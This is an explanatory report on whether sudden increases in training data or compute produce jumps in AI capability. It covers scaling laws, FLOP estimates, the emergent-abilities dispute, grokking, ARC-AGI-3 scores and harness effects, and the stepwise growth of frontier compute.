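# Step-Changes in Data and Computing Power as Causes of Jumps in AI Capability: Private Data, Robot Data, Analog and Quantum Hardware

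## How training turns data and compute into ability

An AI model's ability depends heavily on the data it learns from and the computing power (compute) used to train it. Both have grown fairly smoothly for years, but occasionally a new source of data or a new kind of hardware raises the possibility of a sudden, much larger increase. Researchers have measured how a model's errors shrink as data and compute grow, so they can partly calculate how much ability such an increase would add.

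### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts three English words at about four tokens. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In training, the model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

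All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains how to count the total. Passing one token forward through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working backward through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that, so another 4. Training compute C for a model with N parameters and D tokens is therefore roughly

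C ≈ 6 × N × D

For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind aimed to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule's estimate for Chinchilla is within about 2% of that budget. Its estimate for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, is an eighth too low. These errors hardly matter for forecasting, since Epoch AI treats even its best-documented compute estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three.

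For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to the 49 billion gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this stage of training. Using the full 1.6 trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of more than thirty.

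A FLOP count also doesn't translate directly into time on chips. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of their hardware's peak speed, and the model's design affects the figure. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models for which the rule gives identical compute, and found that those with 32 experts needed a median of 1.69 times the chip-hours of those with one.

### The scaling law

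Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to split a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. Loss is the average surprise at the true next token: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given it. Lower is better. To these results Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula, the scaling law that most later work starts from:

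L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. More data or compute cannot reduce it. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as that amount, D, grows. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives them as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

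The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, so its main problem was a shortage of training text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used nearly the same compute. Its size penalty was slightly higher, at 0.08, but its data penalty was only 0.16, and the total fell from 0.30 to 0.25. Although that drop means giving the right token only about 6% more probability on average, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

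The small exponents matter a great deal for anyone hoping for a windfall of data. Ten times the tokens roughly halves the data penalty and leaves the other two terms alone. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the first tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 0.08, the next by only about 0.04. So what counts is the multiple, not the amount: a trillion extra tokens would transform a model that had one trillion and barely affect one that had thirty. (The formula also assumes fresh text of the same kind. Repeated text is worth less.)

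Before this work, developers followed a 2020 result by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, under which a tenfold larger training budget called for a model 5.5 times bigger but only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and about 20 tokens per parameter became the standard recipe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the near-constant ratio to the exponents α and β being nearly equal. The recipe only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run.

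*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the errors grew as the gap in compute between the two sets of runs widened. The formula predicts loss rather than skill at any particular task.

### Three places to spend compute

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing data, but other stages of training now matter too.

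In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, for example, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human chess games and then gave them chess puzzles. A model wrote out possible lines of play, chose its moves, and earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Training then made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This process uses compute to generate the attempts, compare them with a reference copy of the model, and update the parameters.

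Reinforcement learning takes in information slowly. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning a long attempt may yield only a single pass or fail. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that tasks at the edge of current ability may take a million tokens per attempt, which would give roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Even a little information can be useful, though. On hard puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, although it also reinforced some wrong ones.

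The returns also follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates with an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. Pretraining still sets the starting point. In the chess models, pretraining loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning well, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. If that carries over to large language models, a jump in pretraining data would improve ability both directly and by raising the returns to reinforcement learning. The team found a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, which is encouraging, but that model is far smaller than those at the frontier.

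Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training's share has since grown greatly for at least some products. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the coding-software company Cursor claims that it used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model.

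The remaining use of compute is inference, or running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model has to process three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on before inference has used as much compute as pretraining. Using more compute at inference can also improve ability, since models often answer better after writing out a long chain of reasoning. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1.01 times as much compute to train as the models they came from, but got most of their headline gains from reasoning that was some 30 times longer. Such gains cost money every time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

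Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A developer that suddenly had far more compute could therefore use much of it to find better methods instead of doing a bigger training run.

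### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that produce a better model with the same compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Chinchilla was one example, because it divided the same compute budget better between model size and training data. AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 interview with Epoch AI's director, gives another. Sevilla recalls that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had rebuilt the equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original cost $100,000 in 2019, though some of the saving came from cheaper chips rather than better methods.

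Estimates of the overall pace of improvement are rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the estimated benefit of extra compute differed between families of models.

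Gains from better methods are also hard to separate from gains from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that methods had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes it tested were worth less than a factor of two each. Two changes made up 88% of the gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale): the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the move from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's. Both help more at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a better one, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute of 2017. On this evidence, some of the apparently steady progress in methods came from growth in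 compute, which made a few ideas more valuable. A large step in compute could also increase the value of methods that look unimpressive in small experiments today.

### Step-changes and capability jumps

A step-change is a rise in training data or compute well above what the recent trend would have produced in the same time. A capability jump is a rise in what a system can do, well above the recent trend on the same measure. Both trends are already steep. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a run five times larger than last year's only matches the trend. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year.

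AI capability can jump without a sudden increase in training data or compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 1.81 on that scale. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, was fully released that December and scores 2.28. The gain over those six months was 0.47, compared with about 0.28 on the average trend. Ord estimates that this generation of reasoning models needed only about 1% more training compute than their base models. The extra ability came from a new method and more inference. GPT-5 is a milder case. It beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks in 2025, very likely with less training compute, but its score was roughly on the trend since o1.

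Steps in data or compute that produced no jump in ability are harder to identify. GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, while Epoch AI puts most leading models of the period at under three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the older o1, so its step up in compute over its rivals did not produce a new leader. But the tenfold increase took nearly two years, which is not a step relative to the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs. Both comparisons are fair, so forecasters have to specify the trend they are using before they call anything a step or a jump.

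The scaling law suggests why a step-change in data might raise ability less than expected. New data reduces the penalty for limited data but not the one for limited model size. A developer may also use the new data to train a smaller, cheaper model of the same ability.

The next jump in data could come from private data (digital records that are not openly available, such as messages, company files and medical notes) or from recordings of robots acting in the physical world. The next jump in computing power could come from analog chips, which calculate with currents and voltages, or from quantum computers.

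## Why steady growth in inputs can produce sudden gains in ability

Training data and compute can grow steadily while a model's success at some task stays near zero for years and then climbs within months. Sometimes the jump comes from the structure of the task or the way people score it, without any sudden change inside the model. In other cases, the network has learned something new over a short stretch of training.

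### Tasks with many steps

Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has to complete 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task correctly with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises its chance of success from about 0.5% to about 61%.

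The move from 90% to 99% sounds modest, but it means making a tenth as many mistakes. Steady progress might look more like an error rate that halves at regular intervals, with these chances of success:

| Error rate per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | about 0% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 28% | about 0% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
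| 0.625% | 97% | 73% | 4% |

The agent goes from useless to fairly dependable on the 50-step task over this period, though someone who watched only the 5-step task would conclude that progress was slowing. Success on the 500-step task has barely changed so far, but two more halvings would raise it to 46%.

For small error rates, the chance of success is close to exp(−n × ε), where n is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. The chance of success therefore depends on n × ε, the expected number of mistakes over the whole task. It is 50% when that number is about 0.7, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish half the time.

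Many real agents check their work and repair some mistakes. An agent that learned to do this well could improve abruptly on long tasks even if it made mistakes just as often. Mistakes also tend to cluster in the harder tasks, which makes the average success rate rise more gently than the table suggests, because agents start to succeed at easy tasks before hard ones.

Compute alone may also cut errors slowly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an early projection for models that write computer programs. In it, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the share of programs that work from about 65% to about 75%. A budget of $1 billion lifts it to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. The first tenfold increase removes less than a third of the failures, and even at that rate, cutting failures tenfold would take about seven tenfold increases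 in budget. CSET notes that record pass rates were already above the projection because users had found better ways to apply existing models. A fall in errors as large as the one in the 50-step example probably needs better methods as well as more compute.

CSET also suggests that small improvements could "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities, and the same arithmetic explains how. If a project needs ten programs that all work the first time, a 65% pass rate for each program gives the project a 1% chance of success. At 75% the chance is 6%, and at 90% it is 35%.

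### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues called such sudden gains "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They define an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Much of their evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples of a task and the model gets no further training. Models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then did much better. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the GPT models, whose loss fell smoothly while their reasoning, arithmetic and translation improved abruptly once they passed tens of billions of parameters. Many people concluded that nobody could forecast a large model's abilities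 from small ones.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so the probabilities of getting each part right multiply, as they do with chained steps. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 40% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to about 33%. Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. A model might raise the probability it gives to the right option from 5% to 30% and still score zero because it gives 35% to a wrong option. A small further improvement would then get it full credit.

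Many of these jumps disappear under smoother metrics, such as the probability of each correct token. *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces plots from Schaeffer and colleagues in which claimed emergent abilities become gradual curves when the metric changes. This is strong evidence that many models were improving before their scores rose. The original scores still matter, because a person who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five.

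Du and colleagues raised a more direct objection by comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. They concluded, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that on certain tasks models perform no better than random guessing until their loss falls below a specific threshold, and that continuous metrics don't remove the effect. They therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps that persisted under continuous metrics, but it describes performance beyond the threshold as improving steadily. If so, performance begins to climb at the threshold instead of leaping all at once.

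Loss thresholds also help explain why model size looked like the cause of sudden gains. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compared small transformers of four sizes and found that the larger ones reduced their loss earlier in training. After the same amount of training, a larger model can therefore be past a threshold that a smaller one has not reached.

If abilities do appear when loss falls below certain thresholds, steady growth in data would lower loss gradually, and any new abilities would appear one by one. A sudden tenfold increase in data could bring several at once. Forecasters can't use the scaling law to predict which abilities would appear, or whether any would.

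Some prediction is possible, however. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews work that predicts a model's loss on one body of text from its loss on another. The relationship held across thousands of saved versions of models with different architectures and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens). The paper also covers DataDecide, a 2025 experiment with 25 collections of training text. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the right answers made results on several standard benchmarks over 80% predictable, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. The experiment was designed to help choose between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when models will acquire a skill that none of them has. Still, it supports the practical side of Schaeffer's argument, that a continuous metric can often detect progress while accuracy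 is stuck at chance. Where Du and colleagues are right that the continuous metric is flat too, forecasters get no such warning.

### Sudden learning inside a network

Other researchers have looked inside models, mostly small networks, and found cases in which a particular mechanism forms during training and an ability follows.

The best-known case is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of simple arithmetic, such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours), and held back part of each table as a test. In one run, the network memorised its training examples within about a thousand steps. It did no better than chance on the held-back examples for a long time afterwards, and needed close to a million steps to master them. It trained on the same examples throughout.

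Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network treated numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by adding the angles. This procedure developed gradually while the test score was still flat, and the score rose sharply as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. A researcher who knew what to measure could therefore have anticipated the jump.

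Something similar happens in language models with induction heads. These are small circuits, or groups of connected parts, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that during the same period models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

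These transitions are real and can't be explained by the choice of metric. But they happen within a single training run, so they don't show that one generation of frontier models will be suddenly much more capable than the last. A large model may learn many separate mechanisms at different moments, in which case the small jumps would add up to a smooth loss curve. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar explanation of scaling laws in 2023. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* goes further and treats emergent abilities as transitions of this kind. That may be right, but outsiders can rarely test it on frontier models, because developers seldom release the intermediate versions needed for the test.

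### ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

In 2026, scores on one benchmark rose suddenly while overall AI progress remained steady. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal for themselves. People can solve every game, but the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By early September, the best comparable score was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score was achieved with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the test through the same minimal interface.

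The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising faster with the first reasoning models in 2024 and has since risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. The table compares the two measures. The ARC-AGI-3 scores for April and May come from Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

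| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | early July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | late July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 165.3 (trend value, not a score) |

The index rose by 6.6 points in the less than six months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. This was its usual pace of 14 points a year, but the ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold over the same period. Epoch AI's data for this series end on 1 September, before Astra's release, so the last row gives an estimate from the trend line, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a different broad index.

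ARC-AGI-3's scoring method is part of the explanation. A model's score on each level is the number of actions a human took divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. ARC Prize stops a model when it reaches five times the human number. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, this penalizes exploration, because every experimental move counts against the model. A model also has to complete the levels in order, and later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

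A model that took four times as many actions as a person and cleared only the first level of every game would score 0.4%, close to the best result at launch. A model that cleared four levels out of five at human speed would score 67%, slightly above Astra. If the test only counted levels, the two would score 20% and 80%, which is still a large improvement but a fourfold one instead of 160-fold. Ratios are also unreliable when one score is so close to zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a launch score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6, half the figure in the revised paper.

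Steady general progress can also carry a model quickly through the steep part of a single benchmark. The method behind the Epoch index, which came out of the work by Ho and colleagues, assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's general ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and k is how steeply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. Extra ability hardly changes the score when C is well below D, but changes it quickly when C is near D. A curve drawn through the results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 reaches 62.7% at about 163.6 points on the index, which is two points above Opus 5 and well within the range Epoch AI's trend gives for early September. Astra's score would not require an unusual gain in general ability on that curve.

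But the other models don't fit the curve well. The curve would give GPT-5.5 about 6% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 23%, far more than they scored. Sol and Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, well within its margin of error, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Something more specific than general ability must have contributed.

One candidate is the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record as it grew, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. Similar features raised Astra's score on the games that ARC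 Prize keeps private from 62.7% to 99.9%. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different tests.

The Standard harness avoids that mistake, but it still measures how well a model performs when it loses its private reasoning. Astra scored 35.2% on it with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little reasoning, plausibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it keeps.

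Targeted training may also have contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't identify what Anthropic used. ARC Prize believes that training on large numbers of similar tasks had already weakened the two earlier versions of its benchmark. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. If the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3,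 a step-change in training data for one narrow type of task would have produced a jump on tests of that type.

The improvement was still real, even if the scoring made it look bigger and the harness and training data may have affected when it came. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. With the features that let it keep its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, which would have made scores climb gradually as efficiency improved. Because models went from failing to understand most of these games to understanding most of them, a score that ignored efficiency would also have risen steeply.

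The index is a better measure of change in general ability, but it averages dozens of benchmarks, so it can hide a jump in any one of them. A sudden gain on one test barely moves the average, and gains on different tests at different times can add up to a straight line. The index's steady rise of 14 points a year is therefore compatible with many abrupt changes in particular skills, including some that matter a great deal to users.

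## Why compute grows in steps, and what past steps bought

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but each developer's compute grows in steps. A company typically builds a large cluster (thousands of chips wired together to work on one job), trains a much bigger model on it, and then waits a year or two before trying anything bigger. Several developers have now taken steps of about tenfold. Their results give some idea of how much another step would improve models, although methods also improved from one model to the next.

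### Why developers scale up in bursts

For almost two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no leading developer released a model with much more training compute. CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were reducing interest in ever-larger models. In early 2025, Epoch AI argued that the pause had more ordinary causes.

One reason compute grows in steps is the price of the hardware. Chips last for years and a training run lasts for months, so a developer has to buy a cluster that costs about ten times as much as the run. A model that costs $300 million to train, counting only the chip-hours it uses, needs $3 billion or more of equipment. The developer can use the cluster for other work afterwards, but somebody has to pay the whole sum up front.

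Developers also benefit from waiting for better methods. Epoch AI's high-end estimate is that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given result every five months. At that rate, a developer that delayed a run by ten months would get the equivalent of four times the compute for the same money. Meanwhile, it could use its chips for experiments, serving customers, or distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Eventually, a new model could be so much better than the old one that a big run becomes the better investment.

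Each tenfold increase also needs new hardware and software engineering, and even leading developers have training runs that fail. Data centres take time to build. Even xAI (now SpaceXAI), which was remarkably fast, took four months to bring 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Developers without their own data centres, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had to negotiate with cloud companies that might want to see good results from the last model before paying for the next. Many of these obstacles affect every developer at about the same time, so the whole industry can pause together.

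The waits get longer as the sums get larger. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
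| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

That is roughly an extra year for every tenfold increase. Investors also have reason to fund perhaps ten times more compute and see what it earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. On the existing trend, a lab's first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks longer waits would push it to around 2035. The size of the delay is a guess, but very large steps in conventional hardware should come further apart.

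### The trend across the industry

Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 grew 4.1-fold a year. A simple exponential fitted the data about as well as curves with a break or an acceleration.

At the frontier, a simple exponential isn't the best fit. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, curves with a break around 2018 fit better than a simple exponential in all of about a thousand resamples of the data. Growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after the break. Growth for the largest language models also slowed, around 2020, to about fivefold a year. But these are single slowdowns, and the curves Epoch AI tried allowed no more than one break, so the test couldn't have detected steps every two or three years.

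Pooling data from several developers also smooths out the steps, because one company may be scaling up while another waits. OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone give a compute growth rate of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 63. Five widely spaced models are too few to establish a trend. Including OpenAI's other large models lowers the estimate to 5.3-fold a year, close to the rate for the rest of the industry.

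How large a step GPT-4 was depends on the starting point. It used about ten times more compute than the models just before it. Epoch AI also projected the trend forward from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Fourfold growth a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵, between the two. The step to GPT-4 mostly made up for slow growth in the years before it.

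### What the larger runs bought

The table gives the main cases' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with uncertainty ranges. GPT-5 has no range because its score helps define the scale.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | no figure given | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| Grok 2 | 2024 | similar to GPT-4 | 130.4 (122.0–131.9) |
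| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | ten times GPT-4's pretraining | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147.4 (144.6–150.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150.0 |

These gains are easier to interpret if we know how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same. tmychow points out that Meta's 2024 release of eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, was close to a natural experiment. Three of the models came out on the same day and were trained on roughly the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. On the index, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 115.5, the 70-billion version 125.1, and the 405-billion version 127.7. The largest of the three used about fifty times as much compute as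 the smallest and scored about 12 points higher, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

But most of that gain came between the two smaller models, where scores rose about 10 points per tenfold increase, compared with only about 3.5 between the two larger ones. The scores are uncertain enough that this apparent flattening might not be real. Seven points is a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be off by a factor of two for frontier models.

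GPT-4's step in compute didn't produce a capability jump on the index. GPT-4 came out a year after GPT-3.5 and scored 7 points higher, close to the trend at the time of about 8 points a year. Many people experienced it as a leap, probably in part because ChatGPT had introduced them to GPT-3.5 less than four months earlier. The gain looks large on another measure, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that a version of GPT-3.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 36 seconds, while GPT-4 could complete half of those that take more than five minutes.

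It is hard to say how much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 came from compute. GPT-4 used 68 times more compute, but it also came almost three years later. In its work on training times, Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At that rate, better methods would have been equivalent to a further 22-fold increase in compute between the two models, with a range from 7-fold to 150-fold. Compute may have contributed more than methods did, but we can't tell from this comparison.

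Grok 2 and Grok 3 make a better comparison, because one company built both within a short time. Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times more compute, according to xAI, and scored 8.4 points higher. Based on the middle figure from the Llama models, compute alone would add 7 to 8.5 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 3.5 points instead, compute would explain a little under half of the gain.

Epoch AI thought in early 2025 that some of Grok 3's improvement came from xAI catching up with better methods elsewhere. Grok 2 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 without reaching the frontier, and Grok 3 was only somewhat better than rivals that had used a tenth as much compute. The index, which came later, rates Grok 2 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This suggests that xAI was not as far behind as Epoch thought, though Grok 2's score is one of the less certain ones. The step in compute brought a clear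 improvement over xAI's previous model but only a modest lead over other companies' models.

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, with ten times the pretraining compute and two more years of algorithmic progress. tmychow used the Llama models to predict the gain from ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded that prediction. This is decent evidence that larger pretraining runs still improved models. But the prediction assumes roughly constant methods. At Epoch AI's central rate, two years of better methods should have been equivalent to another ninefold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5 should have scored well above the prediction. Perhaps the returns to compute had fallen, or perhaps much of the progress in those two years did little for very large pretraining runs.

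GPT-4.5 also disappointed at coding, which mattered commercially. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the informal name for Anthropic's October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is smaller and scores 3 points lower on the index. A developer can take a large step in compute, gain about as much general ability as the trend predicts, and still do worse than a cheaper model at the task customers pay for.

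GPT-5 broke the pattern. Its estimated compute is about 3.3 times GPT-4's, though the plausible range runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It scored nearly 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so additional experiments probably used more compute than the smaller final run saved. GPT-5 may also have learned from text generated by a larger model, and there is no agreed way to count that model's compute.

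### Reasoning models changed where the compute goes

GPT-5 could do more with less compute because OpenAI had found a better use for compute in post-training. Post-training had been such a small part of the total training cost that tripling it would add only about 2%. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining. The same methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still match the old performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods match the performance of $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

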